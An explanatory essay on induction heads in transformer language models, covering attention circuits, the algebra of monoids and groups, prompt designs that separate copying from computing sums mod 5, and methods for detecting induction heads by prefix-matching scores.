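# Induction heads in transformers and how they differ from algebraic computation

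## Background: attention heads and monoids

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer language model. On repeated text, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that the same token will follow again. A model can also continue a sequence algebraically, by combining the sequence's elements under a fixed operation, as when it sums a column of numbers or works out the order of some objects after a series of swaps. The two methods give the same answer on some inputs, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of the model's internal parts and of the algebra.

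### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Spacing can affect how a word is split, so "Ralph" may be one token with a space in front but two, "R" and "alph", without it. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). GPT-style models are "decoder-only", meaning that the computation at each position can use that position and earlier ones, but not later ones.

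The first step is a lookup. An embedding matrix $W_E$ supplies a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. From there the model holds one vector per position, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A standard layer has an attention block and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its effect on the stream $h$ as

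$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Unrolling these equations shows that the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that the blocks up to that point have added. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. For a fixed input one can fold most of it into the neighbouring matrices.)

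The additive form of the residual stream matters for analyzing a model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component reads from it by applying a matrix to the vector and writes to it by adding a vector back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces without interfering. What a head writes stays in the stream until a later component removes it, so an early layer can leave information for a later one.

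An MLP applies the same function, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, to the vector $h$ at each position separately, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP can therefore transform information already at a position, but only attention can bring information there from elsewhere in the text.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes logits as scores or unnormalised probabilities. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for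 each head, each MLP and the embedding. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this lets an investigator measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction.

A transformer with no layers is just $W_U W_E$, so its prediction can depend only on the current token. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A model needs attention to use earlier context.

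### Inside one attention head

Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad j \le i.$$

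Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$. If three positions are available and their scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. Position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the stream:

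$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

The four matrices act only in two pairs. Writing out the dot product gives $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$, so $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, called the query-key (QK) circuit, alone determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately. If we run an attention-only model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

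In the first layer one can follow both circuits all the way out to the vocabulary. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the matrices

$$M_{QK} = W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E, \qquad M_{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

An entry of $M_{QK}$ gives the attention score between a query token and a key token, and an entry of $M_{OV}$ gives how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

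The split between the QK and OV circuits can also cause wrong predictions. Suppose a head in a one-layer model has learned to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Its QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit can make "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no information about which word attended to "keep", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their small models.

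In real models, attention scores can depend on position as well as content, and some heads attend mostly to the previous token regardless of what it is. Beyond the first layer, $x_i$ also includes the output of earlier heads, so an early head can change where a later one attends. Elhage and colleagues call this composition of heads, which is unrelated to the composition of algebraic elements described later. Newer architectures also change the standard block. Llama 3, for example, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values.

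### What researchers mean by a circuit

In "QK circuit", the word "circuit" means a product of matrices within one head, but it usually means something bigger. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or representations inside them, and the edges are the flow of information between nodes. The induction circuit, a pair of heads in different layers, is one example. A circuit in this sense explains some behaviour, but the explanation can be correct and still incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may identify a pathway that influences the output and miss others that also contribute. Researchers therefore test a proposed circuit by altering its parts and observing the output.

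### Two senses of in-context learning

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from a proposed link to in-context learning, a term with two meanings. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

In the first sense, in-context learning means that loss falls over the course of a text. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Later tokens are on average easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues measure the effect as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. The measure is still in use, though the sign and the positions vary. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context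 Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares positions 40 to 60 with later windows and counts a drop in loss as positive.

A fall in loss needs no special explanation by itself. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that it follows from ordinary next-token training, especially when the training text mixes several sources but each document comes from only one. The opening tokens then reveal the document's source, and a model must use that information to minimise its loss.

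The second meaning is success on a task that the prompt shows by example. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the usual formal definition. A task is a function $g$, such as English-to-French translation or addition. The prompt lists pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ with $y_i = g(x_i)$, followed by a new input $x_{n+1}$. The model succeeds if its most probable next token is $g(x_{n+1})$.

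Olsson and colleagues report that the two measures correlate on average. They chose the loss measure because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, but they concede that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model's loss can fall because a surname keeps recurring, which would not be evidence that the model can learn a new function from four examples. A result about one sense therefore may not hold for the other.

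### Semigroups, monoids and groups

A binary operation on a set takes two elements of the set and returns an element of the same set. It is associative if $(ab)c = a(bc)$ for all $a$, $b$ and $c$. Addition is associative, but subtraction is not, since $(5-3)-1 = 1$ and $5-(3-1) = 3$.

A semigroup is a set with an associative operation. Examples are the positive integers under addition and the non-empty strings of letters under concatenation, which joins two strings end to end. Neither has an identity element, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Adding one, 0 for the integers and the empty string for the strings, gives a monoid. *Stream programs are monoid homomorphisms with state* (Hou, Arntzenius and Willsey, 2025) defines a monoid as a set with an associative product and an element $\varepsilon$ such that $a\varepsilon = a = \varepsilon a$. A group is a monoid in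 which every element $a$ has an inverse $a^{-1}$ with $aa^{-1} = a^{-1}a = \varepsilon$.

The integers mod 6 under multiplication form a monoid but not a group. The elements are 0 to 5, multiplication keeps only the remainder after dividing by 6, and the identity is 1. Multiplying 2 by each element in turn gives 0, 2, 4, 0, 2, 4. None of these products is 1, so 2 has no inverse. Cancellation also fails, because $2x = 2$ has two solutions, $x = 1$ and $x = 4$. Under addition, the same six numbers do form a group, in which 4 is the inverse of 2.

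The six ways of rearranging three objects form another group, $S_3$. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a permutation as the list of positions to which it sends the first object, the second and so on, and they read products from left to right. Here 213 swaps the first two places and 132 swaps the last two. Start with the objects in the order ABC. Applying 213 and then 132 gives BAC and then BCA, so the product is 312. Applying 132 first gives ACB and then CAB, so the product is 231. $S_3$ is therefore non-commutative. Every element still has an inverse. Each swap undoes itself, and 231 and 312 undo each other.

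Some useful monoids have elements that cannot be undone. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes a three-element "flip-flop" monoid, which has an identity and two elements $a$ and $b$ whose product is always the later one: $ab = b$ and $ba = a$. It models a variable that a program overwrites. It is also aperiodic, meaning that repeatedly multiplying by any one element eventually stops changing the result.

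### Strings and their values

For any alphabet $A$, the set of all finite strings over $A$, including the empty one, is a monoid under concatenation. This is the free monoid on $A$, written $A^*$. It is free in that different strings are always different elements. For example, "2 5 4" and "4" are different elements of the free monoid on the digits, even though both equal 4 as products mod 6.

A homomorphism is a function $f$ between monoids that sends identity to identity and satisfies $f(uv) = f(u)f(v)$. Length is a simple example, since the length of two joined strings is the sum of their lengths and the empty string has length 0. The most important example here is evaluation, which multiplies together the symbols in a string. Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, consider a finite monoid $M$ whose elements are all products of symbols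 from $A$. Evaluation is the only homomorphism from $A^*$ to $M$ that sends each symbol to itself.

Computing that function is the word problem for $M$. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use it to model state tracking, which means maintaining the result of a series of updates to a situation. Their smallest example is a light switch. The elements are 0 (do nothing) and 1 (flip), the operation is addition mod 2, and the string 0011 evaluates to 0 because two flips cancel. Working out where each ball ends up after many swaps is a word problem for a permutation group.

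### The running product

Often one wants the value after every step and not only at the end. The running product of a sequence $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ starts from the identity, $s_0 = e$, and continues with

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\, g_t.$$

Under addition mod 5, the sequence 3, 4, 1 has the running products 3, 2, 3. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) writes the same rule as $g_t \circ s_{t-1}$, with the newest element on the left, the usual order for composing functions. Only the notation differs, but a reader who mixes the two conventions in a non-commutative group will get wrong answers.

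The obvious way to compute $s_t$ is one step at a time. Associativity allows other ways, because every bracketing of a product gives the same value. To prove this, we show by induction on $n$ that any bracketing of $g_1 \cdots g_n$ equals the left-to-right one. Let $P \cdot Q$ be its outermost multiplication. If $Q = g_n$, then $P$ has $n-1$ factors, so by the induction hypothesis we can rebracket it from left to right. Otherwise, the induction hypothesis lets us write $Q$ as $Q' g_n$, and associativity gives $P(Q' g_n) = (PQ')g_n$. Since $PQ'$ has $n-1$ factors, we can rebracket it from left to right too.

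In $S_3$, the sequence 213, 132, 213, 132 has running products 213, 312, 321, 231 from left to right. Multiplying the first pair gives 312, the second pair also gives 312, and the product of those two results is again 231. Associativity allows only this kind of regrouping; exchanging neighbouring elements would in general change the answer.

For eight elements, the step-by-step method needs seven sequential multiplications. Multiplying neighbours in pairs, then pairing the results, takes only three rounds, and in general the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length. This reduction matters a lot for a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions of its input in parallel. The drawback is that the intermediate results are no longer states. For example, the product of the fifth and sixth permutations describes what those two steps would do to any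 arrangement, and the model must combine it with the product of the first four to get the actual order of the objects after six steps.

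## Stating the two rules and choosing inputs that separate them

Suppose a transformer has learned addition mod 5, in which 2+4 makes 6 and therefore 1. It receives the prompt

$$\texttt{2+4=1, 3+3=1, 2+4=}$$

and answers 1. It may have added 2 and 4, or it may have found "2+4=" earlier in the prompt and repeated the token after it. Both methods give 1, so the answer does not favour either explanation. Telling them apart takes prompts on which the methods disagree, and finding such prompts takes an exact statement of each method.

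Copying and computing often give the same answer. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on lists of products from finite groups. Copying an earlier fact could answer about 45% of the queries in lists of 50 facts and about 90% in lists of 200. A high score on randomly chosen prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can compute anything.

### The copying rule

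If each digit, plus sign, equals sign and comma counts as one token, the prompt has 16 tokens, and the last is the third "=".

The simplest copying rule matches only the current token. As Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define it in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, the rule outputs the token right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol $\bot$ if there is none. In the example, the most recent earlier "=" is in "3+3=1", so the rule outputs 1, which is correct only by luck because it comes from a different sum. If we change the middle fact to "3+4=2", the rule outputs 2, even though "2+4=1" is still in the prompt.

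Every answer in this notation follows an "=", so matching "=" alone cannot identify the relevant fact. Matching "4=" or "+4=" is not enough either, because "3+4=2" contains both. The match has to cover all four tokens of "2+4=".

In general, let the sequence be $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and let $k$ be the number of tokens to match. The rule finds an earlier position $i \le n$ with

$$x_{i-1} = x_n, \quad x_{i-2} = x_{n-1}, \quad \ldots, \quad x_{i-k} = x_{n-k+1}$$

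and predicts $x_i$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses the name "$k$-th order induction head" for a head whose attention is highest at exactly these positions. In the original prompt with $k=4$, only $i=5$ qualifies, and $x_5$ is 1. With $k=5$ nothing qualifies, because the last five tokens begin with a comma and the first "2+4=" has no comma before it. So $k$ can be too large as well as too small.

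When several positions match, some formulations of the rule use only the most recent match and others use all of them, as *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) points out. The version in *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses all of them and defines a token's probability as the fraction of matches it follows, which is undefined if there are no matches. Given "2+4=1, 2+4=3, 2+4=", the most recent match gives 3, while using both matches gives 1 and 3 a probability of one half each. The prompts below never contain two full matches, so this choice affects only the one-token rule, for which I use the most recent match.

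Real heads vary in how many tokens they match. Olsson and colleagues' definition covers heads that match the current token, recent tokens or both. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes a trained transformer in which one head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the latest two tokens, using information from previous-token heads in two earlier layers. An investigator therefore has to check how many tokens a particular head matches.

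### The composition rule

The composition rule applies a fixed operation table. For addition mod 5, the table has 25 entries, and the row for 2 reads 2, 3, 4, 0, 1. Given "2+4=", the rule returns 1, the entry for 2 and 4, whatever comes earlier in the prompt.

The rule specifies only inputs and outputs, so a model that stores 25 separate entries follows it, and so does a model that adds the numbers and takes the remainder. Testing single sums cannot separate the two models if both were trained on all 25 sums.

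### Four changes to the prompt

The table gives the predictions for the original prompt and four kinds of change to it. Two of the changes appear again with a different middle fact, for reasons explained below.

| Test | Prompt | Copying, matching "=" only | Copying, matching four tokens | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2+4=1, 3+3=1, 2+4= | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unseen sum | 2+4=1, 3+3=1, 3+4= | 1 | no match | 2 |
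| Swapped operands | 2+4=1, 3+3=1, 4+2= | 1 | no match | 1 |
| Swapped, new middle fact | 2+4=1, 1+2=3, 4+2= | 3 | no match | 1 |
| Planted false fact | 2+4=3, 3+3=1, 2+4= | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Planted, new middle fact | 2+4=3, 3+4=2, 2+4= | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Renamed digits | 3+0=2, 4+4=2, 3+0= | 2 | 2 | 3 by the old table, 2 by the renamed one |
| Renamed and unseen | 3+0=2, 4+4=2, 4+0= | 2 | no match | 4 by the old table, 3 by the renamed one |

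**Unseen sums.** The sum 3+4 is 7, so composition gives 2, and exact copying finds no match. Sanford and colleagues' rule would return $\bot$, but a language model must assign probabilities to real tokens, and inexact matches can still influence them. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) prove that a two-layer induction circuit can weight earlier positions by how much of their context matches, with the weight growing exponentially in the overlap. Both earlier facts share three of their four tokens with "3+4=", and both have the answer 1. A model that copies from near matches should therefore answer 1 rather than 2.

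The test would fail if the middle fact were "1+1=2", because a match on "=" would then give the right answer by accident. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) avoid this in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* by choosing test sums whose answers differ from those of all the examples in the prompt. The prompt should also leave out the swapped version of the query, as in the held-out test by Todd and colleagues.

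Checking whether the answer appears in the prompt doesn't show whether the copying rule would produce it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) distinguishes "extractive" tasks, whose answer is in the input, from "abstractive" ones, whose answer is not. In one extractive example, "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the right answer is "pen", but the copying rule as defined here gives "foil", the token after the earlier colon.

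A sum can also be absent from the prompt but present in the training data. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for functions $z = ax + by$ mod 29 by holding out some input pairs $(x,y)$ from training and, separately, some functions $(a,b)$. Some of their models handled new pairs only for functions they had trained on, and others handled new functions only for pairs they had trained on.

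**Swapped operands.** Addition is commutative, so 4+2 and 2+4 both equal 1. Exact copying has no match for "4+2=", but in the first version of the test, a match on "=" still gives 1. If the middle fact is changed to "1+2=3", a match on "=", "2=" or "+2=" gives 3, and only composition gives 1.

A model could still ignore the order of the operands and answer "4+2=" by copying the answer to "2+4=". This always works for addition, so no choice of digits can expose it, but a non-commutative operation can. In $S_3$, for example, the product of 213 and 132 depends on their order, so a model that copied the answer from one order to the other would be wrong.

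**Planted false facts.** Replacing "2+4=1" with "2+4=3" makes exact copying give 3 while composition still gives 1. This is the only one of the four changes in which exact copying predicts a definite wrong answer. The middle fact matters here too, because if it is "3+3=1", an answer of 1 could come from either composition or matching "=". If it is "3+4=2" instead, matching "=" gives 2, exact copying gives 3 and composition gives 1, as the table shows.

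*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used the same design to test copying against recall of a stored fact, instead of against computing a sum. The researchers gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. In 96% of 10,000 prompts, the model gave the false word (here, "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple").

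How often a model follows a planted fact depends partly on how the prompt presents it. When Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, the planted word's logit fell markedly if the prompt did not repeat the false statement verbatim, as one would expect if the model relies heavily on exact matching. But exact matching does not obviously explain a result in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). Replacing a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it raised the probability of the planted answer in all 31 models tested, by a median of 0.19.

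Suppose we rename the digits throughout the prompt, replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 0. "2+4=1" becomes "3+0=2", and the query becomes "3+0=". The copying rule depends only on which tokens are the same, so it now gives 2, the new name for 1. Olsson and colleagues likewise note that the rule in induction heads works whatever the tokens are, unlike a memorised table of word sequences. A memorised addition table gives 3, because 3+0 is 3 in ordinary arithmetic.

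Some renamings don't separate the two rules. If we double each digit mod 5, "2+4=1" becomes "4+3=2", which is also true. Doubling is a homomorphism from this group to itself, so it turns every true equation into a true equation, and a memorised table still gives correct answers. Adding 1 to each digit raises the left-hand side by 2 and the right-hand side by 1, so it makes every true equation false.

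The renamed prompt distinguishes copying from using the old table, but a model that had worked out the renamed table would also answer 2. Also asking for an unseen sum distinguishes that model from one that copies. Renaming turns "3+4=" into "4+0=", for which the old table gives 4, the renamed table gives 3, and exact copying has no match.

Renaming can also introduce difficulties unrelated to either rule. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a new symbol to each digit and operator, followed by an addition written in those symbols. In some prompts the symbols were words that together formed a question, so that 34825+6071 read as a request for the capital of France. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always identified the task as addition, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek r1 sometimes responded to the question. These models are about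 two years old, and newer ones may do better, but it is safer to use symbols that have no other meaning.

### What the answers leave open

A model that answers 2 to the unseen sum is doing something other than exact copying, but it doesn't necessarily have an addition algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traces arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a particular input pattern and together produce the right answer. A model that works this way can match the composition rule on every prompt in the table.

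A model can also have both mechanisms. If it copies whenever it finds a full match and computes otherwise, it will answer 2 to the unseen sum and 3 to the planted one. The second answer shows that copying determined the output on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the model cannot add. In Ortu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 small usually followed the false facts even though it had stored the true ones.

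The hardest case to rule out is a model that works out a new operation from the prompt. Take the planted prompt "2+4=3, 3+3=1, 2+4=" and suppose the model assumes that the answer has the form $ax + by$ mod 5. The two facts require

$$2a + 4b = 3, \qquad 3a + 3b = 1 \pmod 5.$$

The only solution is $a = 0$, $b = 2$, so the answer is twice the second number. For 2 and 4 that gives 8, which is 3 mod 5, the same answer as copying. This worry is realistic because He and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough functions of this form could infer new ones from examples. Inserting the true fact "4+3=2" before the query removes the ambiguity, because twice 3 is 1 mod 5, not 2, so no function of this form fits all three facts. Copying still gives 3, composition still gives 1, and a match on "=" gives 2.

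Ye and colleagues found this sort of inference in language models that had no special training for it. They tested six models on "off-by-one addition", with examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and all six inferred the extra 1 to some degree. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost always right after eight examples. The renamed prompt in the table is similar, since its facts are ordinary sums mod 5 with 1 subtracted. A model could get "4+0=" right by noticing the subtraction, without having learned the renamed table beforehand.

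Their study of Gemma-2 9B also shows why attention patterns alone cannot establish whether a head is copying. At the final "=", a group of heads attended to the answers of earlier examples, as would heads that match "=" and copy what follows it. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. They then added the outputs of these six heads and three related ones to unrelated prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the expected answer is 3, and the model's preference shifted towards 4. This suggests that the heads attended to earlier answers but output a signal to add 1.

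## How the induction circuit works and how to find it

To apply the copying rule, a model must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. A single head in the first layer cannot do this directly. Position aside, its attention score depends on the current token and the token at the attended position, whereas the copying rule depends on the token just before the attended position. (A later section gives the proof that one layer is not enough.) Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models do this with a pair of heads, one in each layer.

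### The circuit step by step

Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter is one token, and suppose the model is about to predict the fifth token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit writes that earlier token's identity into the residual stream, in a different subspace from the one that holds the position's own token. Each position now carries two pieces of information:

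| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Token before it | none | A | B | C |

In the second layer, the induction head's query at position 4 carries the current token, A. Its keys carry the bottom row of the table. Only position 2 has A in that row, so the head attends to position 2. Its OV circuit then reads B from the middle row at that position and raises B's logit. The token at the attended position therefore determines what the head writes but does not affect where it attends.

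To put numbers on this, give each position a match score of 1 if the token before it equals the current token and 0 otherwise, and multiply by a strength $\beta$. The attention scores are $\beta \cdot [0, 1, 0, 0]$, and the softmax gives position 2 a weight of

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 3}.$$

At $\beta = 4$ this is 54.6/57.6, or about 0.95. At $\beta = 1$ it is 2.7/5.7, or about 0.48, and the other three positions share the rest.

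The difference affects the prediction. Suppose the OV circuit adds 5 times the attention weight to the logit of each attended token. At $\beta = 4$, B gains 4.7 and A gains 0.17 from its two positions together, which multiplies the odds of B against A by about 96. At $\beta = 1$, B gains 2.4 and A gains 1.7, which multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

A longer text needs a stronger match, because every extra position takes a little attention. With 100 positions and one match, $\beta = 4$ gives the right token a weight of 0.36, and raising that back to 0.95 requires a $\beta$ of about 7.5.

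If the current token has not occurred before, all the scores in this sketch are zero and the head spreads its attention evenly. Elhage and colleagues observed that the trained heads they studied instead attend to the first token of the text when there is no match. That token's value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing.

### Repeating a whole phrase

Suppose the model outputs B, and the sequence becomes A B C A B. The query now carries B, and the position with B before it is position 3, which holds C. Once the model outputs C, the query carries C, and the position with C before it is position 4, which holds A. The circuit can repeat A B C indefinitely this way. It performs the same one-step lookup each time, with each output supplying the next query, so it doesn't need to store the phrase.

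This works as long as each token in the phrase has only one continuation. In X A B Y A C X A, the token A is followed first by B and later by C. A head that matches one token gives B and C equal weight, about 0.47 each at $\beta = 4$. A head that matches two tokens can use the X before the final A to select B.

This difference may explain why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some match short prefixes and others match long ones.

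### How the two heads connect

The link between the two heads is a product of their weight matrices. Let $t_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and let primes mark the matrices of the previous-token head. That head adds $W_O' W_V' W_E\, t_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$, so the induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ includes the term

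$$t_i^{\top} M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_O' W_V'\, W_E.$$

Each entry of $M$ is the score for pairing a current token with a preceding token. For the circuit to work on any token, the diagonal entries should be large compared with the others. In the sketch above, $M$ is $\beta$ times the identity matrix, leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the later head's keys use the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head's queries use that output, and in V-composition, the later head's values use it. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. V-composition had little effect on the loss in the two-layer model they analysed.

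"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured the strength of K-composition as the size of the product $(W_Q^{\top} W_K)(W_O' W_V')$ relative to the sizes of its two factors, minus the value expected for random matrices. The paper's original diagram showed the induction heads composing with a single first-layer head, but a bug in the matrix library had distorted it. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. A search that stops at the first previous-token head can therefore miss part of the circuit.

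K-composition also occurs outside induction. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having "a real laugh". The tokens alone do not explain this attention. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia into the position of "a", which the later head read through its keys. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

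Gradient-based methods can also miss the earlier head. The slope of an attention weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1-w)$, which in the four-token example is 0.25 at $\beta = 1$, 0.05 at $\beta = 4$ and 0.001 at $\beta = 8$. As the induction head's attention concentrates on one token, a small change to that token's key has less effect, so a method that ranks components by gradient may give the previous-token head a score near zero even though the circuit depends on it.

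### A second route, through positions

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence that it uses a different induction mechanism. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head attends from position 4 to position 1, the previous copy of A, and copies the vector for position 1 into the stream at position 4. The induction head computes its query from this vector, shifted by one position, so the query matches the key at position 2. The head attends to B as before, but through Q-composition.

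A matrix can do the shifting if the position vectors consist of sines and cosines. With a single frequency $\omega$, the position vector is $p_j = (\cos \omega j, \sin \omega j)$. Rotating $p_j$ through the angle $\omega$ gives $p_{j+1}$ for every $j$. The dot product of the rotated vector with $p_m$ is $\cos(\omega(j+1-m))$, which is largest at $m = j+1$. Using several frequencies prevents other positions from giving equally high scores.

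This route requires position vectors that a head can copy. Elhage and colleagues' models add position information only when they compute queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream. Rotary embeddings, a popular method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, also keep it out of the residual stream. In those models, one would expect the route through a previous-token head.

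The two routes produce the same attention pattern in the induction head. To tell which one a model uses, an investigator has to check whether the earlier head attends to the previous token or to the previous copy of the current token.

### A definition based on behaviour

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties that it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to earlier tokens that followed a copy of the current token, or of several recent tokens.
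- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The definition does not mention a previous-token head or any particular weights, so it covers both routes. Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads from their weights, but that analysis becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore chose a behavioural definition, which applies to a model of any size. Researchers can then investigate separately whether the heads that meet it have the expected mechanism.

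The test uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head can attend to the right token for other reasons. It might attend to "Obama" after "Barack" because the two often go together, without using any earlier "Barack Obama". Random sequences don't follow such associations, so only a token's earlier occurrence in the sequence indicates what comes next. Elhage and colleagues had already run this kind of test with random tokens repeated three times, and their induction heads still attended to the right places.

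### Measuring prefix matching

The search starts with a list of $N$ random tokens, which the investigator feeds to the model twice in a row, usually after a start token. Number the first copy 1 to $N$ and the second $N+1$ to $2N$. At position $t$ in the second copy, the previous occurrence of the current token is at $t-N$, so an induction head should attend to $t-N+1$. The prefix-matching score averages that attention:

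$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \cdots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

For A B C A B C, the formula averages the attention from position 4 to position 2 and from position 5 to position 3. One repeats the measurement on several random sequences and ranks every head in the model by its average.

The start token gives heads somewhere to attend when nothing matches. Olsson and colleagues warn that without it, some heads that do prefix matching on real text get anomalously low scores.

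Researchers differ in how many tokens they repeat when testing for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times and averaged over 10 sequences. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 50 tokens repeated twice and 40 sequences. Fifty is also the default in TransformerLens, a widely used software library, according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats 1,000 common tokens.

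These choices affect the score. With $\beta = 4$, no start token and no accidental repeats, the idealised head from above scores 0.94 when $N = 3$, 0.43 when $N = 50$ and 0.04 when $N = 1{,}000$, because it spreads its attention over more positions. Trained heads may match more sharply or use the first token differently, so their scores may fall less. Still, heads that score 0.4 in different studies may be quite different.

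Depth gives some idea of where to look. The induction heads were in the last layer of Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, while most were in the first half of their models with 24 and 40 layers.

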